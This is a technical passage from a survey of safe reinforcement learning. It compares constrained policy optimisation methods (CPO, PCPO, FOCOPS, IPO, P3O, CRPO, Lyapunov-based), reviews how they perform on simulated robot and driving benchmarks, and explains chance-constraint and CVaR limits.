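Researchers still build on CPO's update. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) applies limits to individual states but keeps CPO's trust region, recovery step and line search. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from CPO's small local problem, with return and cost predicted from only the current policy's data.

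### Projecting back to the limit

CPO's recovery steps earn no reward by design, and the trust region limits their length. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a method (PCPO) that splits each update in two. It first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring cost. If the predicted cost is then above the limit, it moves to the nearest policy that meets the predicted limit. In the notation above, the whole update is

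x = sH⁻¹g_r − m L⁻¹g_c

s = √(2δ / (g_r · H⁻¹g_r))

m = max(0, (s g_c · H⁻¹g_r + J_c(π_k) − d) / (g_c · L⁻¹g_c)).

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. Setting L = H measures distance by KL divergence, while setting L to the identity matrix measures it by the change in the parameters. With L = H, the update is sH⁻¹(g_r − (m/s)g_c), so m/s plays the same role as λ in CPO. The algorithm recalculates m/s at each update and doesn't store it.

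The projection can move the policy further than δ allows. From a speed of 3, the taxi speeds up to 3.3, and the projection then takes it straight to 2.17, where it has 4.7 collisions. The next update lowers the speed to 2.01. In total, the taxi has about 5.7 collisions above its limit, compared with 10.5 under CPO.

Such long moves depend on straight-line predictions far from the current policy. The guarantee reflects this. With the KL projection, PCPO has the same bound as CPO if the current policy is feasible. If it isn't, δ in the bound becomes

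δ + (J_c(π_k) − d)² / (2 g_c · H⁻¹g_c),

so the permitted excess grows with the current violation.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on circle and gathering tasks and on two traffic problems, including one where the agent controlled traffic lights that should stay red for at most 7 seconds at a time. The team reports 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods on average, with about 15% more reward. The KL projection gave steadier gains in reward, while the parameter projection kept closer to the limit.

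All the algorithms in these experiments used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The length of a CPO recovery step is proportional to √δ, so each step was about a tenth as long as in the original experiments. PCPO's projections had no such restriction, which may explain part of its advantage.

### A target policy with the usual multiplier

CPO and PCPO both need H, which makes them slower and harder to implement than PPO. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid it with a method they call FOCOPS. They solve CPO's update as if the policy could have any action probabilities at all, not just those the network can represent. The best policy then has a simple form:

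π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A_r − λA_c) / τ)

For example, the robot's shortcut through a hazard might have a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2. With τ = 1.5, the formula multiplies the shortcut's probability by 1.95 when λ = 1 and by 0.77 when λ = 1.7. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The algorithm trains the network towards these target probabilities by ordinary gradient steps and skips states where the policy has already moved too far.

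In theory, each update finds λ and τ by solving a small optimisation problem, as in CPO. Solving it is impractical for large problems, so FOCOPS fixes τ in advance, keeps λ from one update to the next and adjusts it by the PPO-Lagrangian rule, with a cap. In practice, FOCOPS is therefore a Lagrangian method with a different policy update. Its theoretical bound on violations is the same as CPO's. The bound assumes that the current policy is feasible, and it applies to the ideal target π*, not to the network that approximates it.

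The change to the policy update seems to matter a great deal. FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on each of six simulated robots with speed limits. On the humanoid it earned about 4,530, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 471 despite adjusting its multiplier in a similar way. But CPO's average cost was within the limit on all six robots, while FOCOPS's was over on two, by about 3% in the worse case. One of the two, Swimmer, started outside its limit, and the rising λ brought its cost back to near the limit.

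FOCOPS was not very sensitive to its settings in these tests. Removing the cap on λ reduced performance by 0.3% on average, and other values of τ reduced it by 7.4%.

### Penalties that depend on the distance to the limit

A third approach gives the cost a penalty that changes with how close the policy is to its limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, borrow the logarithmic barrier from classical optimisation. Interior-point Policy Optimization adds one term to PPO's objective:

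maximise L_r + log(d − J_c) / t

L_r is PPO's usual objective for reward, and t is a constant that the designer chooses. As the cost approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the penalty grows before any violation occurs. Differentiating the term gives the price:

λ = 1 / (t(d − J_c))

With t = 20, the marginal penalty per collision is 0.05 when the taxi is one collision below the limit, 0.5 when it is 0.1 below, and 5 when it is 0.01 below. The taxi settles at about 3.98 collisions, where the marginal penalty equals the extra reward it would gain per additional collision. The algorithm doesn't need to store a multiplier, because the distance from the limit determines the marginal penalty.

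The logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the limit, so the objective works only from a strictly feasible policy. Even then, a single noisy batch can push the estimated cost to the limit or above it, so an implementation needs another rule for that case.

Liu, Ding and Liu prove that the barrier reduces the best objective by at most m/t, where m is the number of limits. For the taxi with t = 20, the bound is 0.05, and the actual reduction is almost exactly that. But the proof assumes that any point where the gradient is zero is the best point, which is true of convex problems but not generally of neural networks. The proof also doesn't cover violations during training. A larger t makes the reduction smaller but slows convergence, so they suggest searching for a suitable value.

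On three simulated tasks, IPO reached higher reward at lower cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster. IPO also handles limits on the average cost per step, which CPO does not support, according to the paper.

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) instead applies no penalty inside the limit and a fixed one outside. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use PPO's limited policy changes in place of a trust region. Without those details, the objective is

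maximise J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d),

where κ is a constant. They prove that a finite κ is enough to make this problem equivalent to the constrained one. The reason follows from the inequality for the shadow price λ*. A policy whose cost exceeds the limit by some amount can gain at most λ* times that amount in return. If κ is greater than λ*, it loses more than it gains.

The taxi's λ* is 3. If only collisions above the limit are penalized, a penalty of κ = 5 is large enough to enforce the limit because it exceeds λ*. The taxi's best speed is then exactly 2, and it earns 24. A fixed penalty of 5 on every collision would slow it to 1.2, where it earns 14.4.

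P3O can also find the mixture that no fixed fine selects reliably. Its penalty depends on the average number of collisions and applies only when that average exceeds 0.3. For the taxi that drives either carefully or recklessly, any κ above 40 therefore makes driving recklessly on 20% of days the unique best choice.

The designer still has to choose κ without knowing λ*. If the taxi's pay doubles to 24v, κ = 5 is too small, and the taxi settles at 5.76 collisions. A very large κ is safe in theory, but cost then dominates the policy update whenever the latest batch is over the limit and has no effect on it when the batch is under.

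*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a humanoid robot with a normalised version that depends less on scale. It normalises the reward and cost advantages separately, and corrects the violation term so that the penalty still starts at the limit. Each constraint has its own κ, which still has to be tuned.

### Taking turns between reward and cost

*CRPO* (2020) improves reward when the measured costs are within their limits and otherwise reduces one of the costs that are too high. It therefore doesn't need an objective that combines reward and cost. The policy can start outside the limits, because the algorithm first reduces costs until the policy meets them.

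Suppose each step changes the taxi's speed by 0.01 times the relevant slope. At a speed of 2, a reward step adds 0.12 and a cost step removes about 0.04. The taxi speeds up once to 2.12, where it has about 4.5 collisions, then slows down three times to get back under 4 collisions. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps is 3, the same as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, although this algorithm never calculates a multiplier.

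The taxi is above its limit after three of every four updates, so a designer should deploy a policy whose measured cost was within the limit, which may not be the last one. Smaller steps reduce the excess but slow down learning. The method has a convergence proof that extends to neural networks, with an error that shrinks as the networks get wider.

### An allowance for every state

The methods so far compare the total cost of an episode with the limit. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, turn that single limit into a condition on each state. They use a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory for proving that a system remains stable. Here the function L(s) acts as an allowance for the cost still to come from state s. It must satisfy

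L(s₀) ≤ d

c(s) + γE[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state s,

where s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the next state. The cost now, plus the expected discounted allowance afterwards, can't exceed the present allowance. Applying the second line repeatedly from s₀ shows that any policy that satisfies it has a total cost of at most d.

The method builds L from a feasible baseline policy. It takes the baseline's expected future cost and spreads the unused part of the limit evenly over time. For example, if the baseline has a discounted cost of 15 under a limit of 25 and γ = 0.99, each step gets an extra allowance of (1 − 0.99) × (25 − 15) = 0.1. After each update, the new policy can serve as the next baseline.

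Chow and colleagues use these conditions in two ways. One changes the network's parameters so that the conditions hold on average over the visited states. With the even allowance, this is the same constraint as in CPO, without the line search. The other adds a safety layer to the network that corrects individual actions. If the network proposes action a, the baseline would take a_B, and g is the slope of future cost with respect to the action, the layer outputs

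a − λ(s)g, with λ(s) = max(0, (g · (a − a_B) − e) / (g · g)),

where e is the extra allowance. Suppose a robot's network proposes a speed 0.5 above the baseline's, with g = 2 and e = 0.4. Then λ(s) is 0.15, and the layer reduces the proposed speed by 0.3. The robot still drives 0.2 faster than the baseline, which uses exactly its allowance. The method calculates λ(s) anew for each state. This number measures how strongly to correct an action, not how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

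Unlike CPO, the Lyapunov-based method can reuse stored experience, because it also works with off-policy algorithms such as DDPG. Its guarantee depends on accurate estimates of future cost. On simulated robots, its cost quickly settled below the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around it. But in a simulated navigation task that limited total collision energy, every algorithm ended above the limit, including the Lyapunov-based ones. Chow and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit.

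A real robot running one of the policies then travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided people walking past. In the 2019 abstract, the agent must act only through "safe policies". The published version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, changes this to "near-safe policies", which fits the navigation results better.

### Comparing the methods

P3O and CRPO never calculate a multiplier for cost. The other methods do, but only FOCOPS carries its multiplier over from one update to the next.

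| Method | Needs a feasible start? | How it sets the price | Main settings to tune | Promise during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | For the guarantee; otherwise uses recovery steps | Solves for it at each update | Trust region δ | Bounded excess, if it solves each update exactly |
| PCPO | No | Projection implies it | δ, type of projection | Same bound as CPO, looser when over the limit |
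| FOCOPS | In theory only | Adjusts a stored λ | τ, step size and cap for λ | Same bound as CPO, for the ideal target policy |
| IPO | Yes, strictly within the limit | Calculates it from the remaining room | t | None on violations |
| P3O | No | None; fixed κ above the limit | κ for each cost | None for each policy; right solution if κ is large enough |
| CRPO | No | None | Step size | None for each policy; converges over many updates |
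| Lyapunov-based | Yes, as a baseline | Calculates a correction for each state (safety layer) | Settings of the underlying algorithm | Every policy feasible, if cost estimates are exact |

The published comparisons don't establish an overall ranking. The papers on PCPO, FOCOPS, IPO and P3O each report that the new method beats earlier ones, but they use different tasks and settings. Zhang, Vuong and Ross also point out that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO even in the PCPO paper's own results. A designer can choose more reliably by considering which controller is available at the start of training. IPO and the Lyapunov-based methods suit a system that already has a safe but mediocre controller, while PCPO, P3O and CRPO can start from an untrained network that breaks the limit.

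## How well do trained agents keep to the limit?

Agents trained with an adjusted penalty usually finish close to their cost limit, though often slightly above it. They keep to the limit better when it applies to their own speed than when they have to navigate through clutter. In clutter, they often stay near the limit only by giving up most of the reward. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different results. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators.

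### The 2019 Safety Gym results

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They compared PPO and TRPO, which ignored the limit, with CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Each algorithm trained three times in each environment, for 10 million steps per run, or 100 million with the four-legged Doggo robot. They tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best.

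They scored every agent against unconstrained PPO in the same environment. Return and cost rate are fractions of PPO's. The violation score compares how far the two agents' costs are above the limit at the end of training:

violation = max(0, J_c − 25) / (J_c of PPO − 25)

If PPO ends with 125 unsafe steps per episode, an agent with 45 scores 20/100 = 0.2, and an agent with 25 or fewer scores 0. The averages over all 18 environments were:

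| | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of PPO's excess over the limit, and CPO removed about 41%. A method that aims at the limit will rarely average an excess of exactly 0, because a run that ends slightly above the limit raises the average and a run slightly below doesn't lower it. CPO kept far more of the return than the Lagrangian methods did, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it.

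This reversed the finding of the 2017 CPO paper, where CPO kept the cost closer to its limit than an adjusted multiplier did. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so the reversal did not come from a rival team. The 2019 paper attributes CPO's result to approximation errors in its updates and infers that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks. But the 2019 version of CPO also omitted the learned prediction of future violations, which had given it a safety margin in most of the 2017 experiments.

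A later comparison suggests that results depend on the task. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Ji and colleagues ran CPO on eight tasks. On the four from Safety Gym, CPO ended with 52 to 155 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 25, while a Lagrangian baseline ended with 18 to 24. On the other four, where robots ran or drove in circles, CPO met its limit every time.

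The Lagrangian agents' returns in 2019 were low, but how low depended heavily on the robot. With Point, the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return. With Doggo it earned 0.054, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0. Doggo was capable of the task, since it learned to walk under unconstrained PPO. The penalty probably discouraged it from moving before it had learned to move well, as in the Ant-Circle experiment with fixed penalties. Doggo's violation score of 0.021 is therefore weak evidence about safe walking.

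CPO had the opposite problem with Doggo, keeping 0.552 of PPO's return but scoring 1.065 for violations. That was worse than PPO, which ignored the cost, but better than TRPO, the method CPO builds on, which scored 1.513.

### Fixed and adjusted multipliers over 2,480 runs

In a paper from October 2025, revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen fixed penalty does as well as an adjusted one, which the 2019 experiments had not done. The eight tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. In four, the Point robot circles, travels to goals, presses buttons or pushes an object. In the other four, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant must move forwards as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit.

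They used the trade-off curves described earlier to find the fixed multiplier at which the average cost should equal a given limit. They then trained ten agents with that fixed multiplier, ten with the usual gradient update and ten with PID control, at two limits per task. The limits were 10 and 25 for the Point robot and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. Each of the 2,480 runs, including those used to produce the curves, lasted 35 million steps.

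Eight tasks with two limits each give 16 comparisons. The costs below are averages over the last 5% of training.

| | Best return among methods within the limit | Average cost above the limit | Range of average cost, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 2% to 127% |
| Gradient update | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 78% to 111% |
| PID control | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 41% to 275% |

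In the remaining comparison, Point travelling to goals under a limit of 25, all three methods ended above the limit.

Although 250 training runs on each task went into choosing the fixed multipliers, agents trained with them had an average cost between half the limit and the full limit in only three of the 16 comparisons. On Ant, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 0.52 and an average return of −2,602, while both methods that adjusted the multiplier during training had returns above 3,300. The multiplier chosen for a limit of 400 gave a cost of 506. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses partly to how they smoothed their curves. They also found that the right multiplier differed greatly between tasks and between limits on the same task, and that results varied widely between runs with the same multiplier.

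The gradient update's worst miss was 11% above the limit, without any prior sweep over multipliers. This is a strong result in its favour for anyone who needs an agent to meet a particular cost.

### Why neither update rule won throughout

The best method depended on both the limit and the task. With Point, the gradient update was best in three of the four tasks at a limit of 10, and PID control was best in three of the four at 25. On Hopper, the gradient update was best at 25 and PID control at 400.

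Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the slope of the trade-off curve, which can differ between two limits on the same task. An update rule that works well on one part of the curve may therefore work badly on another. They recommend testing every method at several limits.

The settings may also explain part of the result. The gradient update used a step size of 0.035, while PID control used 0.0001 for both its proportional and integral gains, with no derivative term. If an agent exceeds the limit by 20 unsafe steps, the gradient update raises λ by 0.7. The same excess adds 0.002 to λ through PID's integral term and another 0.002 through its proportional term. With gains this small, PID control is close to a very slow gradient update with hardly any damping.

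The clearest example is the Goal task, where PID control ended with a cost of 30.8 and a return of 24.7 under a limit of 25. Under a limit of 10, the cost was still 27.5 and the return 22.3, so the much tighter limit barely affected the agent. With the gradient update, tightening the limit cut the cost from 25.5 to 9.1 and the return from 22.8 to 6.6. The paper acknowledges testing only one set of gains, which it describes as the most common in practice, so better-tuned PID control might win more often.

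Many of the wins are also narrow. On Walker2d with a limit of 25, PID control scored 3,132 and the gradient update 3,128, but PID control didn't count as within the limit because its average cost was 29.8. On the Button task with the same limit, PID control counted as a success with an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39 over ten runs. If the costs of such runs follow a bell curve, about half of the runs end above 25.

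A designer who deploys one trained policy gets one of those runs, not their average. To make 95% of runs finish within 25, the average would have to be about

25 − 1.645 × 8.39 ≈ 11.2,

assuming that the spread stayed the same. Spoor and colleagues raise the question of whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, for this reason. The alternative is to measure each finished policy and discard those that fail.

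All of these runs used PPO. In preliminary experiments with SAC-Lagrangian, which reuses stored experience, the trade-off curves had different shapes, so the results may not apply to off-policy methods.

### Do other benchmarks agree?

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results for the software library, covers 16 constrained methods on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Eight are navigation tasks for Point and Car, and six have speed limits. All agents trained for 10 million steps with a limit of 25. Counting the tasks on which the average cost was above 25 gives:

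| Method | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 8) | Speed tasks over the limit (of 6) | Average cost in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 8 | 6 | 184 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 1 | 33 |
| PPO with PID control | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 | 29 |
| TRPO with PID control | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 1 | 34 |
| CPO | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| PCPO | 7 | 0 | 43 |
| P3O | 8 | 2 | 50 |

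Every constrained method in the table greatly reduced the cost, but most still exceeded the limit on most navigation tasks. The limit was much easier to meet on the speed tasks. A robot's speed depends mainly on its own actions, while the number of contacts in a cluttered room also depends on a random layout and moving objects, which probably make the cost harder to predict and noisier to measure.

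CPO again exceeded its limit on every navigation task and stayed within it on every speed task, but the gap between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian was smaller than in 2019. On Ray and colleagues' violation measure, OmniSafe's task averages work out to about 0.16 for CPO and 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian. In 2019, CPO scored about 0.36 with both Point and Car. OmniSafe's CPO also earned only about 27% of PPO's return in navigation, while the 2019 version earned all of it with Point and 79% with Car. Two implementations of the same algorithm can evidently balance reward and cost very differently.

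Some agents earned little reward and still exceeded the limit. With the Car robot in the easier Button task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 0.33, compared with 17.51 for unconstrained PPO, and still averaged 55.5 unsafe steps. Avoiding the buttons may not be enough to keep the robot safe in this task, because the moving objects can hit it even when it stands still.

Longer training can recover some of the lost reward. With Point in the easier Goal task, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian earned 13.0, about half of unconstrained PPO's 25.4. Spoor and colleagues' version earned 22.8 at almost the same cost, after 35 million steps instead of 10 million. They also used a larger network and rescaled the gradients, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gain. But in the Button task, their agent earned only 5.6, compared with 4.6 for OmniSafe's and 27.0 for unconstrained PPO, so the limit itself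 seems to keep the reward low in that task.

One simple method, which ends the episode when the agent has used up its allowance, never exceeded the cost limit of 25 on any task. The PPO version got more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all four Button tasks, but its cost was exactly 25.00 on five of the eight navigation tasks, where the forced stop rather than the policy kept it within the limit. A deployed robot could rely on this method only if something could stop the robot safely when its allowance ran out.

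*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, including a drone and two robot arms, and with tasks such as chasing moving targets. Zhao and colleagues built seven constrained methods on TRPO with the same network and training procedure. They set the limit to zero, which the other comparisons did not. Lagrangian methods generally had the lowest costs. CPO and PCPO kept returns close to unconstrained TRPO's but had more violations, especially with complex robots. Zhao and colleagues note that this matches the Safety Gym results.

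The ranking had exceptions. With the robot arms, Lagrangian methods had difficulty earning reward, while methods that correct individual actions did well on both reward and safety. With the legged robots, the correcting methods had difficulty learning safe behaviour. According to the paper's overview, the correcting methods reduced cost better than CPO and the Lagrangian methods, but they rank last for safety in its comparison by category. The drone was much safer with PCPO's projection than with CPO, but other robots were often slightly less safe.

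GUARD also replaced stationary hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot. Zhao and colleagues report that most constrained algorithms behaved more safely in this harder setting. But they score each agent by dividing its cost by TRPO's, and TRPO's cost rose considerably with the ghosts. If TRPO's cost goes from 50 to 100 and a constrained agent's from 20 to 30, the agent's score improves from 0.4 to 0.3 even though it has more violations.

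In all four benchmarks, Lagrangian methods usually incur less cost and earn less reward than CPO in cluttered navigation. This is somewhat weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, because most of the environments descend from Safety Gym, and Spoor and colleagues also used OmniSafe's code. Results for PID control are mixed. It lowered the average cost with both PPO and TRPO in OmniSafe's navigation tasks. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian baseline both met the limit on all four Safety Gym tasks, but PID control earned less reward on each.

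### Speeding and collisions in driving simulators

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods on two simulated driving tasks, with five runs of each. In SpeedLimit, a race car earns reward for driving down an avenue and receives a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a car follows a route through traffic and receives a cost of 1 for every step in which it hits something or leaves the road. The researchers doubled MetaDrive's usual traffic density to make the task harder.

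All five methods reuse stored experience. Safety Layer replaces a risky action with the nearest one that a simple linear model predicts is safe. Recovery RL switches to a second policy when the predicted risk is too high. The Lagrangian method adjusts one multiplier, and Feasible Actor-Critic trains a network to give each state its own multiplier. Exact Penalty Optimization, the team's new method, applies a fixed weight only to cost above the limit, as P3O does.

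| Method | Speeding steps per episode | MetaDrive cost per episode | MetaDrive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 76.3 | 12.9 | 73% |
| Recovery RL | 187.1 | 14.2 | 78% |
| Lagrangian | 7.3 | 9.2 | 74% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.8 | 3.3 | 68% |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 5.4 | 4.3 | 73% |

An unconstrained agent broke the speed limit on almost every step of a 500-step episode. The Lagrangian method reduced this to about 1.5% of steps. MetaDrive doesn't allow as clean a comparison, because the unconstrained algorithm could hardly learn to drive unless its reward included a penalty for crashes.

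Large as the improvement was, the agents did not meet their limit. The last three methods had a limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99. At a steady rate of violations, that permits

0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001

unsafe steps per step, or one in a thousand. A MetaDrive episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the best of the three, with an average of 3.3, had more than three times the permitted number. The Lagrangian method had about nine times as many. These are counts of unsafe steps, so a car that stays off the road for nine steps contributes as much as nine brief collisions. Roughly a quarter of the drives also failed to reach their destination.

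Zhang and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods oscillated and depended heavily on how fast the multiplier changed. The method they proposed was more stable once its fixed weight was large enough, and it had lower costs than the single-multiplier method on both tasks. However, they were evaluating their own method, and on only two tasks. P3O, which uses a similar penalty with PPO, had the highest average cost of the constrained methods in the OmniSafe table above, so the advantage may not extend to other algorithms or to navigation.

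### Unsafe steps before training ends

The cost rates in the 2019 benchmark measure how often agents acted unsafely during training. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 0.245 times PPO's, so it took about a quarter as many unsafe steps while learning. CPO took about two thirds as many as PPO. The Lagrangian methods were therefore safer during training as well as at the end of it.

An agent with a quarter of PPO's unsafe steps can still far exceed the limit. Suppose PPO is unsafe on 20% of the steps in a run of 10 million, which makes 2 million unsafe steps. An agent with 0.245 times as many has 490,000, nearly twice the 250,000 it would have if it averaged exactly 25 per episode throughout. Ray and colleagues reported that the Lagrangian agents more or less reliably met the limit, but this refers only to the agents at the end of training.

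The driving agents show the same difference. With the Lagrangian method, the car in SpeedLimit was speeding on 1.5% of steps by the end of training, but its cost rate was 0.06, or 30,000 of 500,000 steps, presumably because it sped far more often early on. In MetaDrive, a cost rate of 0.02 over a million steps means the car spent about 20,000 steps colliding or off the road during training. Feasible Actor-Critic and Exact Penalty Optimization each had about half as many.

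Reusing experience helps mainly because it shortens training. The 2019 agents needed at least ten times as many steps as the MetaDrive cars, and each extra step is another chance for a violation. Ray and colleagues expected further progress from algorithms that remember past experience or learn a model of the environment, since an agent with an accurate model can reject a dangerous action without trying it.

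*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* describes an agent of this kind. The agent predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences. It carries out a plan only if, compared with the action its ordinary policy would take, the plan's first action has a predicted return at least as high and a predicted cost no higher. The paper reports almost no violations across several Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It also acknowledges that such a model is difficult to learn safely, because the agent may have to encounter some dangerous situations before it can predict them accurately.

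### Evidence from physical robots

All the benchmark and driving results above come from simulators. Two experiments described earlier used real robots. Ha and colleagues trained their policy on the robot itself, while Chow and colleagues only ran an already trained policy on theirs, for 500 metres.

A 500-metre test can reveal a policy that collides often, but it can't confirm a low collision rate. If collisions occur independently, a robot that averages one every 167 metres has about a 5% chance of driving 500 metres without any, because the expected number is 3 and e^−3 is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that a robot collides less than once every 10 kilometres on average, it would have to drive about 30 kilometres without a collision.

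## What can be done when an average limit is too weak?

A designer can instead limit how often bad episodes occur, how bad the worst ones are, or what may happen in each state or each episode. These limits rule out behaviour that an average limit allows, but the agent may earn less reward, training may need more data, or the designer may have to know more about the environment.

Suppose one robot spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, while another spends none there in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both average 25 steps per episode, so both meet an average limit of 25. They are equally harmful if every unsafe step does the same harm, but harm often grows faster than the number of unsafe steps. If the hazard is a hot area, the first robot may cool down after each visit, while the second burns out its motors. If the damage in an episode is the square of the number of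 unsafe steps, it averages 625 for the first robot and 250²/10 = 6,250 for the second.

The table applies five kinds of limit to the two robots. Z is the total cost of an episode, and the thresholds are only examples.

| Limit | Formula | 25 in every episode | 250 in one episode of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[Z] ≤ 25 | 25, within | 25, within |
| Chance constraint | P(Z > 50) ≤ 0.01 | 0, within | 0.1, over |
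| Conditional value at risk | Mean of the worst 10% of episodes ≤ 50 | 25, within | 250, over |
| Every state | Expected cost still to come ≤ 25 in every state the robot reaches | At most 25, within | 250 once the bad episode begins, over |
| Almost sure | P(Z ≤ 25) = 1 | 1, within | 0.9, over |

To meet a limit on episode totals efficiently, an agent usually has to know how much cost it has already accumulated. A robot that has taken 24 unsafe steps should avoid a hazard that it could have crossed at the start of the episode. A policy that receives only information about the robot's surroundings can't distinguish the two situations, so several of the methods below add the accumulated cost to the agent's observations.

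### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

A chance constraint requires P(Z > k) ≤ p, where Z is an episode's cost, k is the highest acceptable cost, and p is the permitted share of episodes above it. This probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 in episodes where Z is above k and 0 in the rest. In principle, the Lagrangian method therefore needs only a new cost, which is 0 until the episode ends and then 1 if Z is above k, and a new limit, with d set to p.

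This cost is hard to learn from because it occurs late and rarely. With p = 0.01 and batches of 30 episodes, a policy exactly at its limit produces no bad episodes in about three out of four batches. The multiplier λ falls a little after each batch without a bad episode and jumps after a batch that has one.

A designer can avoid the problem by setting a strict average limit instead. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that justifies this:

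P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

An average limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step, but it can be much stricter than that 1% target requires. If a robot that enters a hazard always stays for 25 steps, the limit allows it to enter in only one episode out of 2,500, rather than one in 100.

The two sides are equal if the unsafe event can happen only once, for example when the first collision ends the episode. In that case, an average limit is already a chance constraint, and every algorithm from the earlier sections can enforce it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a version for discounted costs, where the limit applies to the probability of failing before a randomly drawn time. With γ = 0.99, that time averages 99 steps, so a failure at step 500 hardly counts.

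Chance constraints also need a fixed period. A robot that fails with probability 0.001 at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but only about 0.005% of surviving 10,000. Over an unlimited period, as Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *EigenSafe*, the probability of staying safe is typically zero from every state, unless some policy can avoid failure altogether. It then can't show which of two policies is safer. Their method learns how fast the probability shrinks. For large t,

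P(safe for t steps from state s) ≈ m · φ(s) · g^t,

where m is a constant, g describes the whole policy and φ(s) compares one state with another. A policy with g = 0.9999 is safer in the long run than one with g = 0.999, whatever state each starts from. Jang and colleagues report reward and safety comparable to those of modern baselines in simulated tasks.

A chance constraint doesn't account for how far a bad episode exceeds the threshold. With k = 50, an episode with 51 unsafe steps counts the same as one with 1,000. Once the robot has passed 50, further violations in that episode don't affect the constraint, so the robot has no reason to avoid them if they earn reward.

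### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction q of episodes. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks it approaches the worst case. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed learning algorithms for limits on CVaR and for chance constraints. They use a formula that avoids sorting the episodes:

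CVaR = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / q ]

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst fraction q of episodes from the rest. If q = 0.2 for the robot with 250 unsafe steps in one episode of ten, the worst fifth of episodes is half 250s and half zeros, so its mean is 125. The formula gives the same answer at ν = 0, since 0.1 × 250/0.2 = 125. At ν = 100 it gives 175, so ν = 100 does not minimize it.

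The algorithm has to find ν as well as the policy and λ. With β for the limit on CVaR, and with step sizes a and η, each batch of episodes leads to these updates:

```
ν ← ν + a λ ( (share of episodes with Z ≥ ν) / q − 1 )
policy: maximise  return − (λ / q) × average of max(0, Z − ν)
λ ← max(0, λ + η ( ν + average of max(0, Z − ν) / q − β ))
```

The first line raises ν if the cost reaches it in more than a fraction q of the episodes, and lowers ν if it does so in fewer. The second penalises only cost above ν, so ordinary episodes incur no penalty. The third is the usual rule for λ, with CVaR in place of the average cost. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Chow and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy if ν changes fastest and λ slowest.

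In their step-by-step versions, the agent also observes a counter that starts at ν and falls as costs accumulate. At the end of the episode, the agent loses λ/q in reward for each unit the counter is below zero. With λ = 2 and q = 0.05, each unsafe step after the counter reaches zero lowers the reward by 40. CVaR therefore keeps discouraging violations after that point, unlike a chance constraint.

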